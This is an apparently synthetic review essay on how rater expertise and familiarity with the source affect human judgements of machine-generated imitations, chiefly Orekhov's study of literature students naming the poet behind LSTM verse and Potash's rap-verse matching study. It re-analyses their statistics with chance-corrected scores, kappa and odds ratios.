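# Rater expertise and familiarity with the source in human evaluation of machine-generated text

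## What judges are asked to do and what they may know

In human evaluation of machine-generated text, people read what a computer program wrote and judge it. Sometimes they rate its quality, and sometimes they say how closely it matches a particular person's writing. In one test of likeness, a student of Russian literature reads four lines of verse composed by a small neural network and says which of four poets (Mandelshtam, Akhmatova, Tsvetaeva, Mayakovsky) they imitate. Orekhov (2023), in *Identifying the style by a qualified reader*, put questions of this kind to 94 students, some of whom could recite Mandelshtam from memory and some of whom could not. This raises the question of whether their answers deserve equal weight, and more generally whether people who know an author well, or who have training in writing, judge imitations better than people who have neither.

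Researchers use human judges mainly because they have nothing better. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) describes human evaluation as the usual gold standard, because most of what makes a text seem human-written is hard to express as a formula. The common automatic scores count the words a generated text shares with a reference text, but a generated message can capture a person's voice perfectly while sharing almost no words with what that person actually sent.

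The case for human judges has narrowed, though. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave the strongest current language models single texts and asked who wrote them. The models matched purpose-built detectors at telling human prose from machine prose, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of all 15 new stories by very widely read authors. Familiarity mattered for the models too. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it had rated as well known to it, 20% of those by authors it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it. But naming the writer of a genuine story doesn't show whether an imitation convinces readers, so testing that still requires asking readers.

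Orekhov argues against the simplest design, in which a judge reads a passage and answers yes or no to "is this in the style of X?" A judge who has never read X can still answer, and the answer may reflect goodwill towards the experimenter, or nothing at all. Orekhov repeats what the paper flags as an unconfirmed rumour about a poetry-generation contest run by the Russian bank Sberbank in 2018. The generator reportedly broke down and began to output real poems by the poets it was supposed to imitate, and the raters marked them as not matching those poets' style. Whether or not this happened, the contest's design had no way to detect such an error.

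### Three kinds of knowledge

Source familiarity is how well a judge already knows the author, person or document that the text imitates, summarises or translates. For example, in *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built language-model imitations from ten years of one volunteer's private messages, and asked seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years to judge them. Such friends can notice that the volunteer would not put something that way, even if they have no training in writing and have never used a chatbot.

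Craft expertise is general training in writing, literature or translation. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 readers from leading American MFA programmes (graduate degrees in creative writing) to judge imitations of fifty authors, including Han Kang and Hunter S. Thompson. A reader with that training can say a good deal about a novelist's sentences even when reading the novelist for the first time, so a judge can have craft expertise without being familiar with the source.

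Generator familiarity is how well a judge knows the habits of the system that produced the text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found five freelancers who were very good at spotting machine-written magazine and newspaper articles. The freelancers didn't need to know the journalists, but they did know that chatbots often use words like "testament" and "crucial". The example doesn't fully isolate generator familiarity, because they used chatbots for jobs such as editing and copywriting, which probably bring some writing skill too.

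A naive reader is someone with neither source familiarity nor craft expertise. This definition allows a naive reader to know chatbots very well, and such readers are presumably becoming more common.

Knowing the subject of a text seems to help surprisingly little in recognising whether a machine wrote it. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study by Fiedler and Döpke in which university lecturers read passages resembling German student theses. They correctly identified 57% of the machine-generated passages and 64% of the human ones. Experienced peer reviewers in shoulder and elbow surgery also struggled to tell machine-generated abstracts from human ones in their own field.

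Judges' familiarity with sources also varies in depth and specialisation. Depth is how much a judge knows about one source, whether in pages read, poems memorised or years of friendship. Specialisation is knowing some sources in a set well and others poorly, so that skill with one does not carry over to another. Only 11% of Orekhov's students matched all three poets in the test correctly, which Orekhov attributes to specialisation. If a study averages over fifty authors and each judge knows five of them well, a real advantage from familiarity could nearly disappear in the average. To detect it, researchers would have to record each judge's familiarity with each author.

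### Four tasks

Most of these experiments use a forced choice, in which the judge must pick one of a fixed number of options. How much researchers can learn from the choice depends a lot on the options.

When judges name the source of the four lines from a list, the correct answer is the poet whose works the network learned from, although no poet wrote the lines. A judge may answer wrongly because they failed to recognize the poet's style or because the network produced lines that don't resemble any poet's work.

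When judges have to pick the genuine text from among imitations, their answers are either right or wrong. Guo and colleagues had judges rank a real reply against generated ones. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a person chats live with two hidden partners, a friend and someone impersonating that friend, and then says which is which. If the imitations come from a machine and the original does not, a judge who knows chatbots well can find the right answer by ruling out whatever sounds like a chatbot, without knowing the person at all. Wellyanto and colleagues avoided this problem in their first study by using human impersonators. The poetry task doesn't have this problem because judges compare the same four lines with every name on the list.

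Judges may instead be asked to choose the closer of two imitations. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed readers a passage by the real author together with two imitations, one by a human writer and one by a model, and asked which better captured the author's style and voice. They called this stylistic fidelity and asked about writing quality separately. Neither imitation is the original, so the task has no answer key and records a preference. If 70% of readers choose one passage, calling the other 30% mistaken would require some outside standard. Seeing the original passage also gives every reader a little familiarity with the source, whatever they knew beforehand.

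The question of whether a human or a machine wrote a text has a right answer, and it need not concern any particular writer's style. Clark and colleagues gave online workers stories, news articles and recipes, on average half of them written by humans. When the machine texts came from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, the workers were right 49.9% of the time and answered "human" about two thirds of the time. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) gathers several later results, including six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions with 50 to 52% accuracy. It concludes that the ability to detect machine text appears to depend on the reader.

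### Prompted and fine-tuned imitations

How an imitation is produced also affects what a judge can notice. In-context prompting means giving a model instructions and sample texts without further training. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave the model 20 excerpts by the author being imitated, a description of the author's style, and an outline of the new passage's content. The human imitators worked from the same materials.

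Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a chosen body of text. The same researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had a model describe what happens in each. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts. Given a new description, the fine-tuned model writes a new passage in a style similar to the author's.

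A model prompted to imitate an author keeps many of its usual writing patterns, and a judge with generator familiarity can notice them. Fine-tuning seems to remove them. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. So a finding about judges of prompted text may not hold for fine-tuned text, even with the same authors and readers. Orekhov's networks each learned to write from a single poet's works, one character at a time, so they are neither prompted models nor fine-tuned ones. One of them produced a word that does not exist in Russian.

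### Scores, agreement and odds

A raw percentage means little without the number of options. The chance rate is the share of right answers that pure guessing would give, one divided by the number of options. The chance-corrected score rescales accuracy so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

chance-corrected score = (share correct − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

Suppose judges are right 51% of the time. With five options, the chance rate is 0.20 and the score is (0.51 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 0.39. With two options, the score is (0.51 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.02, which is barely better than guessing. The correction assumes that a judge who doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any option. But one of Orekhov's lists included an invented poet, and a student who suspected this would be guessing among the other three names.

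For preferences there is no accuracy to compute, and researchers often report inter-rater agreement instead, which is how often judges give the same answer. The usual measure is kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Subtracting chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates. Two judges who each say "human" nine times out of ten, without reading anything, will agree on 82% of texts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but their kappa is zero. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in their own data, where some categories had high percentage agreement but low corrected agreement because nearly every case carried the same label. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two judges. Krippendorff's alpha, which Clark and colleagues use, also corrects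 for chance.

Judges can agree with one another and still be inaccurate, because they can share a mistake. High accuracy does guarantee high agreement, since two judges who are each right 90% of the time on a two-way question must agree at least 80% of the time. In Russell and colleagues' study, the judges who rarely or never wrote with chatbots tended to take any fancy word as a sign of a machine. Two people who both rely on that rule will agree with each other and make the same mistakes. Clark and colleagues found that higher agreement among their workers did not go with higher accuracy, although agreement was so low throughout (alpha of 0.11 at most) that there was little to compare. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) provides a clearer case, in which trainee linguists marked sentences that express an evaluation. On entertainment texts they agreed with one another about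 as well as they did on any other texts, but their match with a senior researcher's labels was among the poorest.

Low agreement is also hard to interpret. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, MFA readers judging the style of prompted imitations had a kappa of 0.58, while general readers had a kappa of 0.10. If readers choose each of two options equally often, a kappa of 0.10 means that two readers agree about 55% of the time. Such low agreement could come from carelessness, inability to see the difference, or real variety in taste, which the researchers had expected. Kappa alone cannot show which.

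The same study reports its preferences as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds are the probability of something happening divided by the probability of it not happening, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here it divides the odds of a reader choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human's, so 1 means no preference. If a reader picks the machine's passage 74% of the time, the odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, for the machine and 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35, for the human, which gives a ratio of about 8. For one comparison, the study reports an odds ratio of 8.16 and a predicted share of 74%. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 0.16 means that readers chose the machine's passage about 29% of the time. Someone who thought 8.16 meant that readers chose the machine eight times as often as the human would have guessed a share of 89% instead of 74%.

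### Why groups of judges are hard to compare

Expert judges are scarce and expensive. Russell and colleagues paid $865 for each person who completed their five experiments, and they had five experts and four non-experts. Guo and colleagues compared seven friends with five strangers. In the human-only rounds of Wellyanto and colleagues' game, friends found the right person 17 times out of 30, a chance-corrected score of 0.13. The 95% interval around their accuracy runs from 39% to 73%, so the result is consistent with both guessing and fairly good recognition. The researchers say that studies of this size can detect only large effects. Collecting more judgements from the same few people adds less information than the total suggests, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 10,920 judgements, but the number of readers, 28, matters most for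 conclusions about trained readers in general. Their analysis allows for this by grouping each reader's answers together.

The groups also tend to differ in ways other than knowledge. Guo and colleagues gave the strangers a basic profile of the volunteer, with work, education and demographic details, while the friends relied on their memories. A stranger might then favour whichever reply best fits the profile, which is a different task from the friends'. The MFA readers had written imitations for the study, working from the packets of excerpts, so they had recent practice that the general readers lacked. Any gap between these two groups therefore combines the effects of years of training and that recent practice.

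Studies usually measure familiarity by asking the judges to report it themselves. Wellyanto and colleagues had players rate their closeness to each other on a five-point scale and averaged the two ratings. Orekhov also used a five-point scale, from never having heard the poet's name to remembering many poems by heart, but asked students only about the poet they had just picked. A student who wrongly chose Akhmatova instead of Mandelshtam rated their familiarity with Akhmatova, so the study did not record how well they knew Mandelshtam. Self-assessments can also be badly wrong. The non-experts in Russell and colleagues' study performed near chance but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

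Papers often omit important details about their judges. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from computational linguistics papers. The papers reported the judges' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but their training for only 18.7% and their language proficiency for 24%. Studies that evaluate a model's output gave less detail than studies that build datasets. Even when a paper reports expertise, readers can't tell from a phrase like "expert annotators" whether the judges were familiar with the author, the craft or the chatbot.

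## Literature students naming the poet behind four generated lines

Orekhov tested whether a small neural network can reproduce a poet's style in as little as four lines, and which readers can recognize it. He advises researchers to use professional readers to judge style because naive readers are no use for it. The published counts are detailed enough to recalculate the results, but they support a much weaker conclusion. One of the study's problems could affect any study that asks judges how well they know an author.

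### The case against yes-or-no ratings

The experiment was partly a reply to Sberbank's poetry contest. The contest announcement, Sberbank's *Соревнование по стихотворному искусственному интеллекту «КлассикAI»* (2018), explains that each program would receive a topic and a set of poems by a classic poet, and had to write on the topic in that poet's style. People would rate the results through a chatbot, and a commission would choose the winners. Finextra's *Sberbank runs AI contest*, a press release from the bank, gives the two criteria as match to the author's style and match to the topic. Neither document states how well the raters should know Russian poetry. Orekhov describes the raters as specially hired, but the announcement mentions only souvenirs for the most active raters.

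He objects that such raters know which poet they are supposed to find, so they may name that poet out of goodwill. He thinks earlier work, such as Potash and colleagues' study of generated rap lyrics, has the same weakness.

Neither document can settle the rumour that Sberbank's raters rejected genuine poems, because the bank wrote both before the contest ended. Orekhov's argument depends only on this being possible, but it's not really an argument against yes-or-no questions. The organisers could have caught the failure by mixing some genuine poems in with the generated ones and checking that raters accepted them. Orekhov's own questionnaire would have missed it. If one of his networks had copied four real lines by Nekrasov, students who recognised them would have picked Nekrasov, and he would have counted this as successful imitation.

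Instead of the yes-or-no question, he proposed asking judges to name the poet the machine is imitating, without telling them who it is. Ideally they would do this unprompted, but Russian poetry has so many notable names that the right one might not come to mind in time, so he settled for a list of four. Judges should also report how well they know the poet they name. They should be professional readers, since he believes only literary scholars and philologists really pay attention to how a text is written and not just to what it says. He chose the participants based on this belief, so the experiment could not test it.

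### Three networks and twelve names

The imitations came from three LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older kind of neural network that processes text in order and keeps a running memory of what came before. The first was trained on 191,000 words by the nineteenth-century poet Nikolay Nekrasov, the second on 39,000 words by Osip Mandelshtam, and the third on 50,000 words of Boris Pasternak's early work. Orekhov picked four lines at random from each network's output. None of the samples rhymes, and they make little sense. In his translation, the Mandelshtam sample ends "They asked for summer on a transparent horseshoe."

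The 94 students were taking bachelor's and master's degrees in literary history at the Higher School of Economics, a Russian university. He would have preferred professors, but their time is too expensive for an experiment of this size. Every student saw all three samples, each with its own list of names:

| Sample | Picked the right poet | Picked someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Nekrasov | 38 (40.4%) | Belov 8, Kuzmin 22, Vyazemsky 26 |
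| Mandelshtam | 41 (43.6%) | Akhmatova 33, Tsvetaeva 19, Mayakovsky 1 |
| Pasternak | 46 (48.9%) | 20, 18 and 10, divided among Mayakovsky, Esenin and Gumilev |

He doesn't label the columns of wrong answers. The first two rows are based on the assumption that these columns follow the order in which he lists the names, which fits his remarks about Belov and Vyazemsky. He gives no such order for the Pasternak list.

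Orekhov added the invented poet, E. Belov, to catch students who answered carelessly. He chose most of the other names to make the task hard. Mandelshtam and Akhmatova belonged to the same literary group, the Acmeists. Mayakovsky is on the Pasternak list because the network made up a word, *novodorodnyj*, and Mayakovsky was fond of making up words.

For each sample, the students chose the correct poet more often than any other. With a chance rate of 25%, the chance-corrected scores are 0.21, 0.25 and 0.32, and all three results would be very unlikely if everyone had been guessing. Still, more than half of these trained readers were wrong about each sample. The Nekrasov network had roughly four times as much text to learn from as each of the others, and the students recognised its poet least often, but the answer lists differ too much to draw any conclusion about the networks from this.

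### Why 0.70 is the same result as 40%

Orekhov relies less on these percentages than on a "macro-average accuracy" of 0.702, 0.718 and 0.744, which the abstract gives as at least 0.7 for each model. This is the same result on another scale, though it sounds far better than 40%.

The measure comes from the testing of classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. It turns each name on the list into a separate yes-or-no question, and it gives a student credit for every wrong name they left alone. On "is it Nekrasov?", 38 of the 94 students were right. On "is it Belov?", 86 were right, because only 8 had picked him. On Kuzmin 72 were right, and on Vyazemsky 68. The average over the four questions is

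(38 + 86 + 72 + 68) / (4 × 94) = 264 / 376 = 0.702

A student who wrongly picks Vyazemsky makes two mistakes, one about Vyazemsky and one about Nekrasov, but is still right that the poet is neither Belov nor Kuzmin. So a wrong answer earns half marks. With four names this gives

macro-average accuracy = (1 + share correct) / 2

Guessing, at 25% correct, scores 0.625, and a class that got every answer wrong would still score 0.5. The 0.70 for Nekrasov is therefore only a little above guessing. Guessing scores even higher with longer lists, and would reach 0.82 with ten names.

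He uses the measure because a right answer is worth more when there are several wrong ones to avoid. That's true, but the chance-corrected score already accounts for it.

### What the students may have recognised

There is good evidence that the students could tell the poet's century, but only weak evidence that they could tell Nekrasov from Vyazemsky, the two nineteenth-century poets on their list. Of the 94 students, 64 picked one of these two, compared with the 47 expected from guessing. Those 64 split 38 to 26 between the two poets, and guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

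In the Mandelshtam answers, 74 students picked one of the two Acmeists, splitting 41 to 33. Coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about four times in ten. Orekhov had predicted that choosing between the two poets would be hard.

But the word *plat'e* in the sample may also explain Akhmatova's 33 votes. Modern readers take it to mean a woman's dress, and he expected it to make students think of a woman poet. That could account for 52 of the 53 wrong answers, which named Akhmatova or Tsvetaeva, both women. The sample's horseshoe could also have led students to the right answer, Mandelshtam, since one of his best-known poems is called "The Horseshoe Finder". In the Nekrasov sample, *kartochka*, "card", could similarly mislead readers because it suggests twentieth-century ration cards, although Nekrasov himself used the word for playing cards.

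One sample per poet is too few to separate the poet's style from accidents like these. The usual margin of error on each percentage, about ten points either way, accounts only for which students were asked. Another four lines from the same network might have scored 25% or 70%, and asking more students about the original four would not show how much the score varies from sample to sample.

The Belov option also complicates the result. If every student had ruled him out and guessed among the other three names, about 31 would have been right, and 38 or more would have been right about 9% of the time. But eight students did pick him. All eight said they had never heard the name, which Orekhov takes as a sign that students answered seriously. This does suggest that they were honest about what they knew, but it is weaker evidence against guessing. People who pick at random choose Belov only a quarter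 of the time, so eight votes for him are what about 32 random guessers would produce.

### Quoting by heart

To test whether familiarity helps, Orekhov used the five-point scale to separate students who could quote at least a few lines by the poet they had picked (the top two points) from those who could not (the lower three).

Being able to quote a poet is an appealing measure of source familiarity because it is more concrete than "I know this author in general terms". The researcher could also have checked it by asking for the lines, but did not. The measure has obvious gaps, since someone may remember two poems from school and have read nothing else by the poet, or may have read the collected works and be unable to recite any of them.

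He reports that accuracy was higher among students who could quote, much higher for Nekrasov and slightly higher for the other two. He doesn't give the results for students who could not quote, but subtracting one of his tables from the other gives them. The first three columns below come from that subtraction, and the last comes from a calculation explained later.

| Sample | Right, among those who could quote their pick | Right, among those who could not | Gap in points | Gap if everyone had guessed |
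|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nekrasov | 29 of 36 (81%) | 9 of 58 (16%) | +65 | +63 |
| Mandelshtam | 35 of 76 (46%) | 6 of 18 (33%) | +13 | +2 |
| Pasternak | 35 of 74 (47%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −8 | −7 |

For Pasternak the advantage is reversed. Orekhov writes that accuracy was "still growing" in the two weaker cases, but 48.9% of all students recognised Pasternak and only 47.3% of those who could quote their pick did. With just 18 and 20 students unable to quote, neither of the smaller gaps is distinguishable from zero. (His macro-average for the Nekrasov quoters is 0.87, where the formula above gives 0.90. He seems to have averaged over three names because nobody in this group had picked Belov.)

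That leaves Nekrasov, where the gap is very large. But students rated their familiarity with only the poet they picked. A student who knows dozens of Nekrasov's poems by heart might take these four lines for Vyazemsky's. If she can't quote Vyazemsky, she counts as a student who could not quote and was wrong. If she had picked Nekrasov, she would have counted as one who could quote and was right, even though her knowledge of poetry would be the same.

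The comparison depends heavily on which poets people memorise. Of the 38 students who picked Nekrasov, 29 could quote him, compared with 6 of the 22 who picked Kuzmin and 1 of the 26 who picked Vyazemsky. Nobody can quote Belov. When the right answer is the only widely memorised poet on the list, most students who can quote their pick will have picked correctly, whether or not they recognised anything in the lines.

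It's possible to estimate how large a gap this would produce by itself. Suppose that no student could recognise any style and each name got a quarter of the votes. Suppose also that the share of each poet's pickers who could quote that poet stayed as it was in the real data: 76% for Nekrasov, 27% for Kuzmin, 4% for Vyazemsky and none for Belov. Then the share of quoters who were right would be

0.76 / (0.76 + 0.27 + 0.04 + 0) = 71%

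and the same calculation for students who could not quote gives 8%. That is a gap of 63 points with no skill involved, against 65 in the real data. Doing the same for the other two lists, where most of the poets are widely memorised, gives a tiny gap for Mandelshtam and a reversed one for Pasternak.

The estimate is rough. Students may tend to pick poets they know, so the shares among those who picked a poet needn't match the shares among all 94 students, and Mayakovsky's share on the Mandelshtam list is based on one person. The pattern isn't evidence that students who knew Nekrasov well were better at recognising him, because this questionnaire would have produced much the same pattern if they weren't. They may still have been better, so the estimate doesn't show that familiarity is useless.

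Orekhov acknowledges that he should ideally have asked about every poet on each list, and says he kept the questionnaire short to get 94 qualified people to complete it. Leaving out those questions removes the main evidence for the claim that familiarity helps, though he presents it as a loss of completeness.

### Whether skill on one poet carries over to another

Of the students, 11% matched all three poets correctly, 30% matched two, 41% matched one and 18% matched none. Orekhov attributed these results to specialisation.

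The share of students who got all three poets right, 11%, is slightly higher than the 9% or so expected if a student's answer on one poet had nothing to do with their answers on the others. The expected figure is the product of the three observed rates of correct answers, 0.404 × 0.436 × 0.489. On the same assumption, 17% of students would get none right, 41% one and 33% two. The difficulty of the questions is therefore enough to explain why so few students got full marks.

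The numbers of students who got none right and all three right are each within a student or two of the calculated figures. Both should be higher than calculated if some students were simply better readers of poetry than others, and lower if students who knew, say, Pasternak tended not to know Nekrasov. Orekhov's cautious wording still holds, because knowing one poet's style evidently didn't guarantee recognising another's. But lucky guesses would also produce unrelated answers, and one question per poet isn't enough to distinguish guessing from recognition.

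He also looks at which poets students got right together. The most common pair is Pasternak and Mandelshtam, with 22 students, and he suggests that these students have an interest in modernist poetry. But students found these two poets easiest, so this pair should be the most common even if the answers were unrelated, in which case 20 students would be expected to get both right. The other pairs are Nekrasov with Mandelshtam (19 students, against 17 expected) and Pasternak with Nekrasov (17, against 19). Chance could easily produce differences of two students. Students may have a taste for modernism, but it would have to be much stronger to show up here.

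The ten students with full marks picked the right poet each time, so they are the only students who reported their familiarity with all three imitated poets. Only four of them could quote all three, and Orekhov notes that success in this group was not associated with knowing poetry by heart. Among all correct answers, the shares from students who could quote the poet were 76%, 85% and 76%. Multiplying these gives an expected figure of about five in ten, and a difference of one student is too small to be meaningful in a group this size. The best performers therefore don't seem to have known the poets better than other students who got an answer right.

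### The missing naive readers

Orekhov concludes that "it is not reasonable to involve a naive reader in style assessment tasks," but he tested no naive readers. All 94 judges were studying literary history, and even a literature student who can't quote Vyazemsky has years of training in reading verse. Even without its flaw, his comparison was between people who differed in how well they knew the source but who all had craft expertise.

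The people closest to the missing group are the 178 surveyed in *Guess who?* (Tikhonov and Yamshchikov, 2018). *Learning Literary Style End-to-end with Artificial Neural Networks* (Yamshchikov and Tikhonov, 2019) describes the survey in more detail. Respondents were recruited through social media and only had to be fluent in Russian. Each read 16 four-line verses, half by Pushkin, Esenin and the rock musicians Yegor Letov and Zemfira, and half by an LSTM imitating those four. For each verse, they chose between the four names and "an artificial neural network".

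These readers credited the imitations to the intended author 31% of the time for Pushkin, 61% for Esenin and 40% each for Letov and Zemfira. Corrected for chance with five options, their average score is 0.29, compared with 0.26 for Orekhov's literature students.

Literary training may still help. A nineteenth-century classic and two rock singers are easier to tell apart than two Acmeists. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov also filtered the generated verses for rhyme and rhythm and threw out any with obvious mistakes, while Orekhov used lines at random. Readers with doubts could answer "neural network", which was correct, and between 29% and 51% did. Nobody asked these volunteers what they had read, and people who agree to sort 16 verses for a stranger on social media may well like poetry, so we can't call them naive readers in the strict sense. But the survey makes it hard to maintain that only people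 with literary training can do better than guessing at this kind of task.

It also includes genuine verse, which Orekhov's experiment lacks. The same readers correctly named the poet behind the real verses between 56% and 62% of the time. For Pushkin they scored 62% on the real verses and 31% on the imitations, so they knew his style and the network fell short of it. For Esenin they scored 56% on the real verses and 61% on the imitations, so the imitations were about as recognisable as the real verses. In the English version of the survey, 140 readers recognised genuine Lewis Carroll only 20% of the time, which is the chance rate. Their 7% for the imitation of Carroll is therefore very little evidence about the network. Without such a comparison, Orekhov's 40% for Nekrasov could be due to a poor imitation, readers who were poor at recognising the poets, or four lines being too few to identify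 any poet.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether craft expertise helps readers judge poetry. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 32 humanities students and 18 graduates each read six poems, some by established poets and some by a language model writing under the name Naomi Efron. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the model's poems as human, about what guessing would produce. Koziev and Sinev (2026), in *Computational Approaches to Automatic Poetry Generation and Evaluation*, describe a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues with 500 assessors, in which the 30 poetry experts were better than the others at telling generated poems from human ones. Both studies tested whether readers could recognise machine-written poems, and a reader could be good at that without being able to tell Mandelshtam from Akhmatova.

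The age of the networks also limits the finding. Transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, have largely replaced LSTMs in poetry generation, according to Koziev and Sinev. In notes published with the Mandelshtam network on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Orekhov maintains that the old networks still do better than modern ones on poetic style, but offers no comparison. When the lines are nearly nonsense, a judge has little beyond vocabulary and rhythm to go on. A fluent modern imitation also has arguments, images and a train of thought, so literary training might be either more or less useful for judging it.

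His experiment shows that literature students can name the poet behind a few lines of LSTM verse somewhat more often than chance. His advice may still be right. People who have never read Nekrasov plausibly can't recognise him, and readers who know none of the names on the list almost certainly can't. These data don't show how much reading is enough, or whether literary training adds anything once a person has done that reading.

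### A design that could test the advice

A better experiment would recruit people with and without literary training, and within each group some who know the poets well and some who don't. This would separate craft expertise from familiarity with the source, two things that Orekhov's sample combines. The researchers would measure everyone's familiarity with every poet on the list before showing anyone a generated line. They could still use the ability to quote a poet by heart as a measure, but they should ask people to produce the lines instead of relying on self-report.

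All the samples should share one list of names, so that Nekrasov is the right answer for some samples and a wrong one for others. If people pick Nekrasov simply because they know him, they will also pick him when the lines imitate Pasternak, and the researchers can correct his score for that habit. The list should leave out invented poets and poets whom hardly anyone has memorised.

Each poet would need many samples, perhaps twenty, so that a single detail such as a dress or a horseshoe can't decide the result. Half should be genuine but little-known verses, to show whether a group can recognise the poet at all and to catch the failure in the Sberbank rumour. The most informative analysis would compare each person's scores for two poets. It would test whether the difference favours Pasternak more among people who know him better than Nekrasov than among people who know Nekrasov better. General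 intelligence, effort and love of quizzes would affect both of a person's scores and largely cancel out.

With 94 people in each of two groups, each answering one question, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points. Having the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference would take about 370 people per group. Asking each person many questions would reduce the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of questions.

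Even if literature students clearly outperformed naive readers, that wouldn't automatically justify excluding the naive readers. Suppose naive readers had half the students' chance-corrected score but made no systematic mistakes. A researcher comparing two poetry generators could then get roughly the same precision from four times as many naive readers, who might well cost less. The advice to exclude them would be justified if they scored at chance on genuine verse, as the English readers did with Lewis Carroll, because adding more readers who are guessing wouldn't help distinguish the generators. It would also be justified if they consistently preferred the wrong generator, for example because they took any old-fashioned word as a sign of Nekrasov.

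## Raters who are shown samples of the source

Readers who know Nekrasov or Pasternak well are hard to recruit, and most authors have no such readers. If a program imitates a Reddit user or a student on a course forum, no rater will have read that person before. Researchers therefore often show raters some of the author's writing beside the imitation and ask them to compare the two. This gives every rater the same small amount of familiarity with the source, but a page of samples may not be a substitute for years of reading the author.

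### Matching rap verses

Potash, Romanov and Rumshisky (2016), in *Evaluating Creative Language Generation*, proposed a task in which raters don't need to remember the artist's work. A rater reads one rap verse, then four others, and picks the one closest in style to the first. One of the four is a real verse by the target artist, and the other three are by other artists. Each verse appears on four pages, with three different artists each time, so that it is compared with all twelve other artists. Orekhov thought that raters in this study knew which answer the researchers wanted, but that doesn't seem to fit the task as described, since raters only choose among four verses.

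In the published version, Potash, Romanov and Rumshisky (2018) tested eleven artists. They trained an LSTM on each artist's lyrics and used it to generate five verses. As a control, they picked five of the artist's real verses at random. Two native English-speaking rap fans judged each page, which gave 40 judgements of real verses per artist (5 verses × 4 pages × 2 raters) and 40 of generated ones. Guessing would get 10 of each 40 right.

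| Artist | Real verses matched, of 40 | Generated verses matched, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GZA | 21 (52.5%) | 13 (32.5%) |
| Sage Francis | 21 (52.5%) | 9 (22.5%) |
| DMX | 16 (40%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Tupac | 14 (35%) | 18 (45%) |
| Jay Z | 14 (35%) | 9 (22.5%) |
| Drake | 13 (32.5%) | 15 (37.5%) |
| Aesop Rock | 12 (30%) | 15 (37.5%) |
| Lil' Wayne | 11 (27.5%) | 15 (37.5%) |
| Fabolous | 10 (25%) | 18 (45%) |
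| Notorious B.I.G. | 10 (25%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| Eminem | 5 (12.5%) | 14 (35%) |
| All eleven | 147 of 440 (33.4%) | 148 of 440 (33.6%) |

The near-equal averages could mean that the networks captured each artist's style as well as the real verses did, as Potash and colleagues concluded, or that raters could barely detect style in any of the verses. Real verses beat guessing by only 8.4 points, a chance-corrected score of 0.11, so a network that had learned nothing about its artist would have trailed them by the same amount. The margin of error on the difference between the two averages is about 6 points, and probably more, because raters judged each verse eight times and those judgements aren't independent. A network that had picked up half of what raters could recognise would have trailed by about 4.2 points, which is within that margin.

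The sampling error for a single artist is much larger. Someone who guesses on 40 pages gets between 5 and 15 right 96% of the time. Eight of the eleven scores for real verses fall in that range, as do nine of the eleven for generated ones. Eminem's 5 is weak evidence that raters avoided choosing him, because if everyone had guessed on every artist, there would still be a 38% chance of at least one score that low. The two scores of 21 are unlikely to come from guessing, which produces a score that high about once in 5,700 attempts.

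GZA and Sage Francis are therefore the best test of the networks, because raters could clearly match their real verses. Raters matched the generated verses to these two artists correctly only 22 times out of 80, against 42 for the real verses and 20 expected from guessing. For the other nine artists, raters did slightly better on the generated verses than on the real ones (126 of 360 against 105), which evens out the averages. Picking the two highest scores after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, since some of their lead was probably luck. Still, if the networks had learned styles that raters could detect, the artists with the most recognisable verses should tend to have the most recognisable imitations. Across the eleven artists the correlation is instead negative (−0.41), though with so few artists this could easily be chance.

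Potash and colleagues also suggested a more interesting explanation, that a network trained on everything an artist wrote may produce a kind of average verse. Such a verse would resemble many of the artist's verses, while two real verses picked at random may have little in common. Their evidence is that when both raters of a page chose the same verse, it was by the target artist 43.5% of the time for generated verses and 37.1% for real ones. But these figures are averages of eleven percentages, one of which is 100% for Aesop Rock, based on two pages. Pooling the pages gives 29 of 75 (39%) for generated verses and 35 of 93 (38%) for real ones, so these data don't support the explanation, though it may be right.

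The researchers did not report how well the fans knew each artist, so the study can't link knowledge to accuracy. A fan who knew GZA's albums might have recognised his verses without comparing them to the samples, or the verses might have been distinctive enough for anyone to match.

### What the raters had in common

The two raters chose the same verse on 42.3% of the pages with real verses and 34.1% of those with generated ones, where guessing would give 25%. The first figure is surprisingly high for people who were right a third of the time. If their choices had been otherwise independent, they would have agreed on the same wrong verse on about 33 of the 220 pages, but they did so on 58. On the 20 pages testing Eminem's real verses, they agreed 10 times, each time on a verse by another artist.

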